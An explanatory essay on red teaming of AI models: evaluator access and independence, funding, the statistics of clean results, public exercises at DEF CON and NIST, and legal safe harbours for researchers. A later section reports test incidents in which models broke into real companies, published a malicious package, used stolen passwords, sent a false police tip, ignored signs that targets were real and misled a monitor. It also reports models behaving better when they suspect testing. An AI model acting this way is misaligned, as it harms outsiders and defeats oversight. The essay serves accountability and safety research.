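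Next, OpenAI chooses which version the testers see. Testing an early model without safeguards reveals its raw abilities, but the model is awkward to use and may perform worse than the finished one. Testing a nearly finished model shows whether the safeguards work. Testing the released product is the most realistic, but by then the public has it too. Testers might use the product itself, an API that lets them run many prompts automatically, or an interface that shows several replies side by side.

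Testers rate the danger of each reply and explain the rating. OpenAI's staff then decide whether a reply broke an existing policy, whether they need a new policy, and which prompts to turn into automatic tests. For example, testers found that GPT-4o sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI built safeguards against this and tests to detect it.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits of red teaming. Results go out of date as the model changes. The work is expensive and can distress the testers. A newly discovered attack may help criminals if it leaks, and early access can give a researcher or business an unfair advantage. As models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

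Ahmad and colleagues also say that independent experts strengthen trust by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". That benefit is limited because, under this method, OpenAI chooses the experts, decides what they can access and judges their findings. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that somebody outside the company needs to set thresholds for red teaming.

Early in 2024, companies and campaigners disagreed over how far any duty to use outside testers should go. NIST had asked the public for advice on the guidelines President Biden had ordered, and Feffer and colleagues read the replies. Almost everyone wanted a clearer definition of red teaming, including companies with long experience of it. Google asked for "flexible" guidelines and wanted external testing only "where necessary and technologically feasible". It also thought developers should not have to publish most flaws unless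 users had to act or an attacker had already exploited them. Intel preferred to start with technical specialists and add experts on particular harms as needed, to control costs.

Civil society groups wanted outsiders involved from the start and throughout a model's life. The Center for AI Safety asked for testers who resemble the expected users, as well as people skilled at breaking models. Mozilla wanted independent audits and better tools for auditors. Feffer and colleagues accuse the companies of deflecting responsibility, and note that Google did not explain how anyone would judge feasibility. Cost and secrecy are fair concerns, but if the developer alone decides what is feasible, it can exempt itself from the duty.

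The companies' current policies, which Charnock and colleagues collected, still contain similar conditions. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework provides for external evaluations "as appropriate", and Anthropic's policy uses the same phrase. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". A company could skip outside testing for a given model and still comply with any of these policies.

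The companies' public pledges have gone much further. In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. The following month, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work under these terms and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

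### Time, access and leaks

Until recently, outside testers often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they should instead work inside the developer, with access to its systems, staff and documents. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A check just before release would have come too late. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in the argument because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing holds regardless.

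The time allowed has grown since then. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI and spent six. According to Charnock and colleagues, the two groups could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In November, OpenAI agreed to longer visits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. If all six work full time, their visit will total roughly 500 working days, compared with 15 for METR's visit to Anthropic in March.

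Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements still do not provide the employee-level access Altman had pledged. He does praise the four organisations OpenAI chose and notes that it let them in voluntarily. Apollo's own announcement supports his criticism, as it refers to "scoped rules of access".

Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators stay permanently, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants, instead of making fixed-length visits. A fixed end date discourages evaluators from following up a surprising result in the last week, and a developer's systems change quickly between visits. But evaluators who stay a long time may grow fond of the people they are checking. To limit this risk, colleagues who work elsewhere could review their findings, and the evaluators could rotate.

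Developers object that people with this much access might leak confidential information. An embedded evaluator may overhear plans unrelated to the test or learn how a company's engineers solve problems, and a contract cannot erase that knowledge. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the risk but think companies can manage it. Evaluators can work in separate rooms on company laptops that log what they open. In American patent cases, experts already examine an opponent's source code on a secured computer and take no copies away. Evaluators could also agree to wait before joining a rival, which would make them less of a risk than employees who can leave for a competitor at once. Testing on site can also be safer than remote testing, because the developer does not have to open sensitive systems to the internet.

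Companies can also use these precautions to hide bad news. A company that controls the evaluators' notes, or can cancel the agreement before they publish, can suppress a finding without disputing it. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer remove sensitive details but not unfavourable conclusions, and would have the evaluators say whether the missing material matters. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, so readers of its reports should at least learn what the team could not see.

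Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their results have little influence on decisions about developing models. Developers that volunteer for outside scrutiny also risk creating evidence that could be used against them in court, a risk that competitors avoid by refusing. Charnock and colleagues mention a court order that forced the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach.

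### Paying without choosing

A tester who wants more work has a reason to please the client. Suppose two firms test chatbots, and one passes 90% of models while the other passes 60%. If developers choose the tester, the lenient firm will soon have most of the business, and the strict one will have to relax its standards or close. Each firm will get about half the work, whatever it finds, if a third party assigns it at random.

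Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare the present arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk. The analogy does not show that any AI tester has softened a report for money. But the incentive is the same, and outsiders would find it hard to spot a softened report when the developer also controls the evidence.

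Kalkar and colleagues want developers to keep paying for evaluations, because they profit from the product and create its risks, but not to choose their evaluators. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed fund would collect compulsory fees, charging more for bigger evaluations, and would select and pay the evaluator. It would also keep a reserve for repeat tests that neither the developer nor the original evaluator could veto. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. In Britain, the financial regulator can order an independent review of a firm at the firm's expense and can appoint the reviewer. Developer funding is probably much less harmful when the developer cannot choose, dismiss or silence the tester.

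The fees would have to be compulsory. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund its Oversight Board, which hears appeals over the company's decisions on users' posts. The trust puts the money outside Meta's direct control, but the board still depends on Meta to add more. The four authors all belong to an AI evaluation foundation, so their scheme would bring work to their own field, though that doesn't make their reasoning wrong.

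Public money is the main alternative to having developers pay. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked NIST to set the minimum time, money and computing power that developers must give outside testers. They admitted that this could undermine the testers' independence, and suggested that governments might provide funds or computers instead. A proposal to use federally funded research centres as assessors would also put the cost on taxpayers.

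Personal ties are harder to regulate than fees. Many frontier AI experts own shares in the leading companies, so banning all shareholders would exclude many of the people able to do the job. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar only the lead auditor from holding shares in the company under audit, and have the rest of the team declare theirs. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in it, and the European Union has its own tests of independence. These rules don't address a worry that Kalkar and colleagues report, that testers and developers' staff often share friends, career paths and ideas about which AI risks matter. The two groups can therefore overlook the same harm even if they are financially independent of each other.

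### Government testers

A developer cannot dismiss a government tester or hire a different one. Ee and colleagues suggested that developers might have to work with government agencies on weapons tests that depend on secret knowledge.

A shortage of skilled staff is a weakness of government testing. Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that regulators had limited expertise and information, and urged governments to build up both quickly. Kalkar and colleagues see salary caps, budget limits and changes of government as possible reasons to put the body that approves evaluators outside the state. The changes to the American and British lists of harms show that politics can directly affect testing. Officials can also keep their work from the public, as the White House has done with its testing framework.

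Access to a model for testing may depend on others' goodwill, particularly for a smaller country. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines Kenya's part in a joint exercise to test AI agents. Kenya got access through the exercise, and the public record does not show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. A government in that position would struggle to repeat a test, or to check a year later that the developer had fixed a fault. The paper proposes giving each participant its own access to the model and computing power, on written terms lasting several years. Each would also lead the work on at least one kind of harm and decide how to measure it, because otherwise a country may supply testers for an exercise based on others' priorities.

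### Researchers nobody chose

Anyone with an account can attack a chatbot, so academics, journalists and hobbyists can study questions that a developer would rather not fund. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did this with its chatbot tests.

Outside researchers usually start testing after release, when any harm may already have begun, and they see only what customers see. Limits on how many prompts an account may send slow large tests. Ee and colleagues argued that ordinary commercial access may not be enough to assess a model accurately. They wanted developers or governments to set up special access that would let researchers retrain a model or compare it with related models without being able to copy it.

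Developers can also ignore outside researchers' findings. Feffer and colleagues found that companies' public responses to research on attacks had been muted and that most of the weaknesses had persisted. One exception involved academics who got ChatGPT to output some of its training data. OpenAI made the attack harder, but only after the academics published it, 90 days after first telling the company. It also changed its terms of use to forbid the attack, which may have deterred honest researchers more than people trying to steal data.

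### When another company builds the product

All these testers might examine the developer's model and still miss a fault in the bank's chatbot. OpenAI recognised this problem in its comments to NIST, saying that it retests ChatGPT when its interface changes, even if the underlying model doesn't. A bank makes a much bigger change than that when it connects a model to account balances.

Ee and colleagues put most of the responsibility on the developer. Safety training late in development may make bad answers rarer without removing them, so it is better to fix the cause early, for example by choosing the training data more carefully. Only the developer can do that. It would also be wasteful for 500 banks renting the same faulty model to each find and patch the fault.

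But the developer cannot foresee every use. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that one firm uses to draft emails and another uses to screen job applicants, where only the screening might need an independent test. They would limit each finding to the version and setting tested, so that a company could not automatically apply it to another product, country or group of users. Some settings also need different testers. One proposal they describe would put disabled people on red teams and test AI tools in homes and workplaces.

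The difficulty, as the bank's case showed, is that each company holds only part of the information. The bank's part includes complaints, conversation records and what its staff learn when they step in after the chatbot fails. Kalkar and colleagues describe a case in Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency relied on an outside software company to extract data from its automated system. When the state auditor asked for records, the agency failed to supply complete and reliable data in time, which hampered later audits.

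They would require developers to share what they know with whoever tests the finished product, under security rules. The bank would then learn how the model behaves in its chatbot without seeing the developer's trade secrets, and the developer would learn of the model's faults without reading the bank's customer records. They also accept that a company's own tests or existing industry rules are sometimes enough, so the obligation need not be heavy for every product. A regulator could reasonably ask for more in the case of the bank's chatbot, because it has access to customers' balances.

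## What red-team exercises have found and what they can prove

Suppose the bank's testers attack the chatbot 1,000 times and never get usable fraud advice out of it. This shows only that these testers did not find a flaw with the prompts they used, which is not enough for the bank to tell its customers that the chatbot is safe. A single successful attack would have proved that a flaw exists. How reassuring the result is depends on how hard and how well the testers looked.

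### Why a clean result proves so little

If a flaw appears at random in one of every 10,000 attempts on average, the chance that 1,000 attempts all miss it is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.905. The bank's testers would therefore find nothing about nine times out of ten. They would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the flaw at least once. If customers then held a million conversations with the chatbot in a year, the flaw would appear in about 100 of those conversations.

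After 1,000 attempts with no failures, the bank can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. A rate just under that would still mean nearly 3,000 failures in a million conversations.

Even this modest claim assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what users will do. Neither is usually true in red teaming. Rewording one hopeless prompt 10,000 times reveals little more than rewording it ten times, and a fraudster who has read about a trick online may succeed on the first try. "We found nothing" therefore means little until the testers also say how many attempts they made, how varied the attempts were, what skills the team had and which version of the chatbot they attacked.

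Real failures can be so rare that a sample of test records is likely to miss them. In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 security tests for cases in which a model had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six such runs, about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the records at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of them. The full search also missed a batch of records that contained a seventh.

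The bank also can't tell from a successful attack how often customers will encounter the flaw, or whether a thief gains anything he couldn't find with a search engine.

CSET, which held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, thinks that when a company says it will red-team a model for safety, the public often hears a promise that the model will be safe afterwards. The exercise is only an attempt to measure how safe the model is, and CSET would treat the results as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions".

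### Two and a half days at DEF CON

A large crowd can find many flaws in AI models without measuring much. At the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight language models, one each from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. They exchanged more than 165,000 messages with the models, according to the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire). There were about 17,000 conversations, averaging roughly ten messages each. Mislove (2023), writing for the White House science office in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, called the event the first public assessment of its kind.

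The organisers set 21 challenges and grouped them under the principles of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of how AI should treat people. The challenges included making a model reveal a hidden credit card number, assert that some group of people is less valuable than others, and claim to be a licensed therapist. Friedler and colleagues, who sent observers, report that judges accepted about half of all submissions as genuine failures. The credit card challenge drew more than 2,000 submissions, and over 1,000 of them succeeded.

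However, players presumably submitted the conversations they thought had worked and abandoned the rest, so the models did not necessarily fail half the time. Calculating a failure rate would require counting the abandoned attempts as well.

The organisers' summary, which appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, gives more detail on how the models failed. The best attacks were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. Players asked for a story or a role play, or spoke with authority about a subject until the model agreed with something false. A user who mentions his own opinions while asking a question can cause the same failure by accident. The flaw is hard to fix with a filter, since one that blocked every request for a story would also block legitimate requests from novelists. The organisers also found that the models mostly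 matched the user's aggression without increasing it, and in a few cases calmed the conversation.

Nobody could use the event to rank the models. The published conversations omitted the developers' names, and the eight systems differed in kind. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a finished service with extra layers of protection. Differences in the number of successful attacks would have reflected what each company chose to supply and which model the players happened to get.

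The fixed list of challenges helped the judges agree, but it also kept players from looking for harms that nobody had thought of. Some players told Friedler and colleagues that the event was not really red teaming for that reason. The people who wrote the report included staff of Google and Cohere, two of the companies under test, though they stated that they had done their analysis independently. The companies could use the conversations to test later models, but they decided for themselves what to repair.

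### A pilot with television spoilers, and a missing report

A year later, NIST tried a more structured design in a pilot of its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). It worked on the red-teaming part with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that had helped to organise the DEF CON event. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any adult living in the United States could enrol and that 457 did. They attacked three language models online in September and October 2024.

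The tasks were deliberately harmless stand-ins for more serious failures. Players tried to make a television guide reveal the ending of a series, a meal planner ignore somebody's allergies, and a travel adviser give false directions, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. The spoiler, for instance, represented private or dangerous information that a model ought to withhold. But developers specifically train their models to refuse requests about weapons, and few have trained one to withhold spoilers, so getting a model to reveal a spoiler may be little evidence that it would also reveal information about weapons.

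NIST also counted it as a failure when an application withheld information it should have given. Otherwise, a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score.

The whole pilot, according to the abstract by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, covered seven applications from five organisations. NIST tested them in three ways: with fixed lists of prompts, with red teamers, and with people using them normally. NIST (2025) then combined annotators' verdicts and testers' questionnaires into a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. It published scores for three examples:

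| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel adviser | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Of the three products, only the travel adviser got its worst score from red teaming. For the meal planner, eight fixed prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs revealed more problems than human attackers did. The three examples are small, and NIST warns against comparing applications. Still, a company that had relied on red teaming alone would have thought two of the three products safer than the other tests suggested.

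Scoring was difficult even when the secret was only a plot twist. In one set of 741 judgements, which NIST lists as non-calibrated, annotators found that an application had broken its rules 185 times and followed them 445 times, and they could not tell in the other 111 cases (15 per cent).

The 30 best players then went to a second event in October 2024, at a conference on machine learning and security in Arlington, Virginia. Working in two teams, they attacked office software from four suppliers, including a video generator. They also tried planning attacks with NIST's Generative AI Profile to see whether its broad risk categories helped in practice. Kennedy and colleagues do not name the government body that helped organise the event.

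NIST published its findings on the online pilot in November 2025 but never published the report on the Arlington event. One of the players confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and said the report had documented the flaws and the attacks. The reason is less certain. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarizes a WIRED investigation, whose unnamed sources said that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too, so the change of president may not be the whole explanation. Either way, customers of the four suppliers never got to read what the testers had found, and the suppliers faced no public pressure to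 fix the flaws.

### What the critics want changed

The most frequent complaint is that red teaming lacks a common method, a problem already evident at the Pittsburgh meeting. Participants in CSET's workshop thought that the field still had no established best practices. Majumdar and colleagues add that most testing happens in English.

NIST has started to publish a method for assessing AI systems. In August 2026, NIST (2026) asked for comments on a draft framework called TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). The framework takes an organisation through four stages of designing an assessment for its own system, and UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland, describes the aim as repeatable evidence. In September, NIST published a planning manual based on the ARIA pilot. A shared procedure would let a second team repeat the bank's test, but the bank's result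 still wouldn't be comparable with an airline's because each would choose its own harms and prompts.

For comparisons, CSET proposes giving testers both the finished model and a version without its defences. If 400 of the bank's 1,000 prompts worked on the bare model and 30 worked on the finished chatbot, the defences stopped 370 of the 400. With only the figure of 30, testers couldn't tell whether the defences were good or the prompts were weak.

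CSET also suggests measuring "edit distance", which is how much one text differs from another. If a tester could once get past the filters by changing five characters of a forbidden request, but has to change 60 after an update, the filters have probably improved. The measure is crude, because a long role-play story counts as a large change even though an attacker can copy one from a website in seconds.

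The critics also object that nobody has to act on the findings. Friedler and colleagues want a company to commit money and staff to repairs before an exercise begins, and to offer redress if the product has already harmed someone. Majumdar and colleagues say a serious exercise includes recording each problem, ranking it, fixing it and checking that the fix has not caused another. They call red teaming without those steps "merely a performative exercise". They do not expect a company to fix everything. A law that required this would treat the most trivial findings the same as the most serious. It might be more workable to require companies to record every finding, what they decided to do about it, and why.

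DEF CON's organisers tried to address some of this at their second event, in 2024. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how the event borrowed from computer security, where an outsider who finds a flaw sends the maker a structured report and may earn a bounty. A useful report on the bank's chatbot would give the chatbot's version, the prompts, how often they worked and which of the bank's own statements the result contradicts. The bank could then repeat the attack before and after a repair, though a reporting format only helps a company that wants to make repairs. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* called the event's attention to process and rigour a step in the right direction.

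CSET considers making unwilling developers liable for harm, but it sees two difficulties. The harm from a chatbot's answer is hard to quantify, and a company could pay for its mistakes while still keeping its testing secret.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a broader criticism in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, based on 26 interviews and visits to three public events. They find that most exercises consist of typing prompts into a finished system. The public can complain about a product but not influence its design, and nobody examines the organisation that built it. Majumdar and colleagues would start red teaming by asking whether AI is needed and continue until the company retires the product. A duty to do this would be harder to enforce than one based on counting successful attacks, because no one can say exactly when a team has finished questioning a plan.

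Kennedy and colleagues still defend public exercises. They argue that local participants know the languages and customs of the people who will use a product, and that small firms get testing they could not otherwise afford. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence and the Singaporean government ran an exercise on bias across nine countries and languages, and Singapore is using the results to build benchmarks that others can run again. Several of the paper's authors work for Humane Intelligence, which organises these events, but the benchmarks are a practical benefit regardless.

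### When the test does the damage

A chatbot that gives a tester bad advice in a closed session harms nobody else. But in 2026, tests of AI agents that can run programs and reach other computers began to harm outsiders.

The Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, prompted Anthropic to search its records, and it found the runs mentioned above. All of them were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and one outside firm had built them all. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm.

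In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the practice machine, found the real company online and broke into it in four runs, obtaining passwords and several hundred rows of live data. In each of these runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python code. It needed an email address to open an account there. It first tried to find money for a phone number to register one, then found a free email provider instead. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems.

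An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outsiders in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic at first blamed mainly an operational mistake, saying that somebody had left a connection open and the models had reasonably taken the real internet for part of the game. On 9 September, after a longer investigation, it withdrew much of that explanation. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model mention possible harm more often but did not much change what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Anthropic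 concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and had pursued the task recklessly. It also acknowledged that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude had written.

Anthropic's normal pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its boundaries. After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It also agreed to let METR investigate independently for at least eight weeks.

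Much of the fault lay in arrangements around the model, which gives some support to Singh and colleagues, who want to examine organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) drew attention to how AI companies secure their test environments. To comply with a law that requires testing for dangerous abilities, companies must run dangerous software, often with its safeguards switched off to reveal what it can do.

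Anthropic paused its security tests and changed how it runs them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the new rules, which also apply to outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and somebody checks this before every evaluation.
- Testers first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment.
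- They confirm that the task has a solution, since a model with an impossible task tends to look for one elsewhere.
- They phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet may be false.
- A monitor watches the run as it happens and ends it if the model goes out of bounds.

These precautions are sensible, but they make testing more expensive, and a university group may find them harder to meet than a specialist firm. They were also too late or too narrow to prevent another embarrassment. On 9 October, Anthropic released *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers milder cases from ordinary tests and office use. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions on data that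 required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), one model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, and the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems.

Anthropic judged that these cases had done minimal harm and were much less serious than the break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but somewhat weakens the evidence, because an agent that customers will send to real websites may meet traps, broken pages and unhelpful forms that no imitation includes. In its July post, Anthropic had asked for a wider discussion of how to weigh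 the realism of internet access against the danger.

### When the model notices the test

Another weakness of imitations is that a model may recognise them. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted by the financial news site Upstox, said that the model sometimes reasoned about whether it was being tested, and generally behaved somewhat better when it suspected it was. Anthropic did not think this had hidden any important problem, because it had also examined the model's inner workings and its behaviour in pilot use.

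A small effect on behaviour can still distort a measurement. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the conversations it classifies as tests and 5 per cent of those it classifies as real. If it classifies 60 per cent of a red team's conversations as tests, the team will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.6 per cent, about half the 5 per cent that customers will encounter.

Red-team exercises can also overstate the danger. Anthropic built an imitation of the Mythos 5 exercise and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have held back on the real internet, in which case the 30 per cent figure overstates the danger. But Mythos 5 had made the same statement while attacking real companies. Its reasoning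 also misled one of Anthropic's automatic monitors, which would have passed the run as harmless.

Releasing a model to a small group of customers first avoids part of this difficulty, since their requests are real. CSET recommends these limited releases as a supplement to red teaming, mainly because they show how people actually use a product. They also expose those customers to whatever the red team missed. A flaw that appears once in 10,000 conversations would probably still go unseen in a few thousand.

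## Legal protection for outside testers

People the developer never invited to test a model often find the flaws that its own tests and a limited release missed. Invited testers have a contract that permits their attacks, but everyone else is bound by the terms of service, which customers accept when they open an account and which usually forbid much of what a red team does. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found such bans at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney, among others. They want companies to promise not to punish honest testers who follow stated rules. Lawyers call such a promise, from a company or a government, a safe harbour.

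### From a new account to a published flaw

Suppose a doctoral student who studies fraud wants to know whether a popular chatbot will write convincing fake messages from a bank. She opens an account and accepts the terms, which forbid fraudulent content and any attempt to get past the filters. The first time she uses a role-play prompt to try to get past them, she breaks her contract with the company, whatever her motives.

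She then sends 3,000 variations. She looks just like a thief to the company's monitoring software, and it closes her account, which also ends her other research on the same model. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The artist Reid Southen, one of the co-authors, had shown that Midjourney's image generator reproduced other people's work. The company repeatedly suspended him without warning and blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard for him to return. Its terms warned users that if their copyright infringement cost the company money, "we're going to come find You".

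If the student opens a second account under another name, she runs a greater risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law on computer misuse. The CFAA punishes people who use a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have, and it allows some victims to sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the CFAA merely by misusing information they have permission to see. The justices left open whether a written policy can by itself put part of a computer off limits. Sending a forbidden prompt from a valid account therefore probably gives a company weak grounds for a claim, but if the company has already banned her, it can more easily argue that she had no permission to use its system at all.

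Copyright law becomes relevant if she breaks a technical lock, for example by decrypting part of the chatbot's app to see how its filters work. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking locks that control access to copyrighted works, even if the person copies nothing. Companies have used both laws against security researchers. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

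Suppose a tester gets a reply containing what looks like another customer's home address. The usual rules for security research require her to stop, report the leak at once and delete her copy. She could measure the leak better by continuing, but she would be collecting strangers' personal data, and it would be harder to say she had acted in good faith.

If an outside tester breaks a company's terms by getting its model to write fraud messages, her report to the company is also a written admission that she did so. The report may go to a team that handles only conventional security flaws and rejects it as out of scope. Researchers usually give a company about 90 days before they publish. Publishing her prompts would let criminals copy them, but withholding them would keep other researchers from checking her work. Some companies also restrict publication. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne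 rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's policy is that researchers should not reveal a security flaw without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

Some researchers respond to these risks by choosing milder subjects or sharing results only with close contacts. In early 2024, much independent work focused on Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download and attack without an account, and on OpenAI's models, partly because OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. The public may therefore have learned most about the models that were easiest to test, rather than the most dangerous ones. Longpre et al. base this account on informal conversations among themselves and with colleagues. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone too worried to start, so it cannot show how much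 research the rules have prevented.

### A legal promise and a technical one

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two commitments. One is a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue or threaten researchers who follow its published rules for finding and reporting flaws. The company would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, give up any claim under Section 1201, and waive the parts of its terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

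The technical safe harbour deals with closed accounts. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise honest researchers. It would also reopen accounts it had closed by mistake, run an appeals process that outsiders could see, and agree not to restrict research because the results might hurt its interests. The student would need this protection as well as a promise not to sue, because a company could keep that promise and still ban her permanently.

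In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the rules cover, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and report their findings promptly. Both promises would cover testing for any behaviour that the usage policy forbids, including hate speech and false information. The safe harbours that companies offered in early 2024 mostly covered conventional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to an account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who had acted in good faith, so either could have withdrawn its protection after an embarrassing discovery. Longpre and colleagues consider it essential that companies give up this power.

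More than 100 researchers, journalists and lawyers had signed an accompanying open letter when the paper came out in March 2024. They included Percy Liang of Stanford University, a co-author of the paper, the investigative journalist Julia Angwin, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the limits of that protection were unclear. In June three of the paper's co-authors, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), took the argument to Washington in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They pointed out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but had done nothing similar for AI safety research.

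### Could a fraudster claim to be a researcher?

One objection is that criminals would claim the same protection. A fraudster whose account the company has closed, for example, could say he was only testing the filters.

Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects people for their conduct, regardless of who they are, and that someone reviews that conduct afterwards. The fraudster would have to show that he had reported the flaw, harmed nobody and kept within the law. If he had sent his messages to real customers, the company could still sue him. *Safe Harbor*, the standard terms of the bug bounty company HackerOne, likewise excludes research done for extortion and defers to common practice among security researchers in borderline cases.

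This works well for the legal promise, because a court can decide months later who was telling the truth. It works less well for the technical promise, because a company has to decide whether to keep an account open while the person may still be misusing it. Appeals also cost money. If a developer closes 10,000 accounts for attempted fraud, including 20 that belong to researchers, and 5 per cent of the other users appeal by posing as researchers, its staff will have to review 499 false appeals along with the 20 genuine ones. They could reject most of the false appeals quickly by asking each user for a flaw report sent before the account was closed.

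Longpre and colleagues also suggest letting universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance. Each organisation would give its researchers access through its own traceable key and would answer for any misuse. The developer would then not have to judge every applicant. This would help a doctoral student more than an artist like Southen, who might have no institution to vouch for him and so would still need the appeals process. Neither arrangement is enough for the most dangerous subjects. If a model gives usable weapon instructions to someone posing as a researcher, closing the account the next day does not retrieve them, so a developer could reasonably require prior approval for those tests.

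### Getting the report to everyone affected

If the student's role-play trick also worked on three other companies' chatbots, she would have to find four contacts, follow four sets of rules and accept four different risks of punishment to report it. The banks and shops that have built products on those models might never hear from her.

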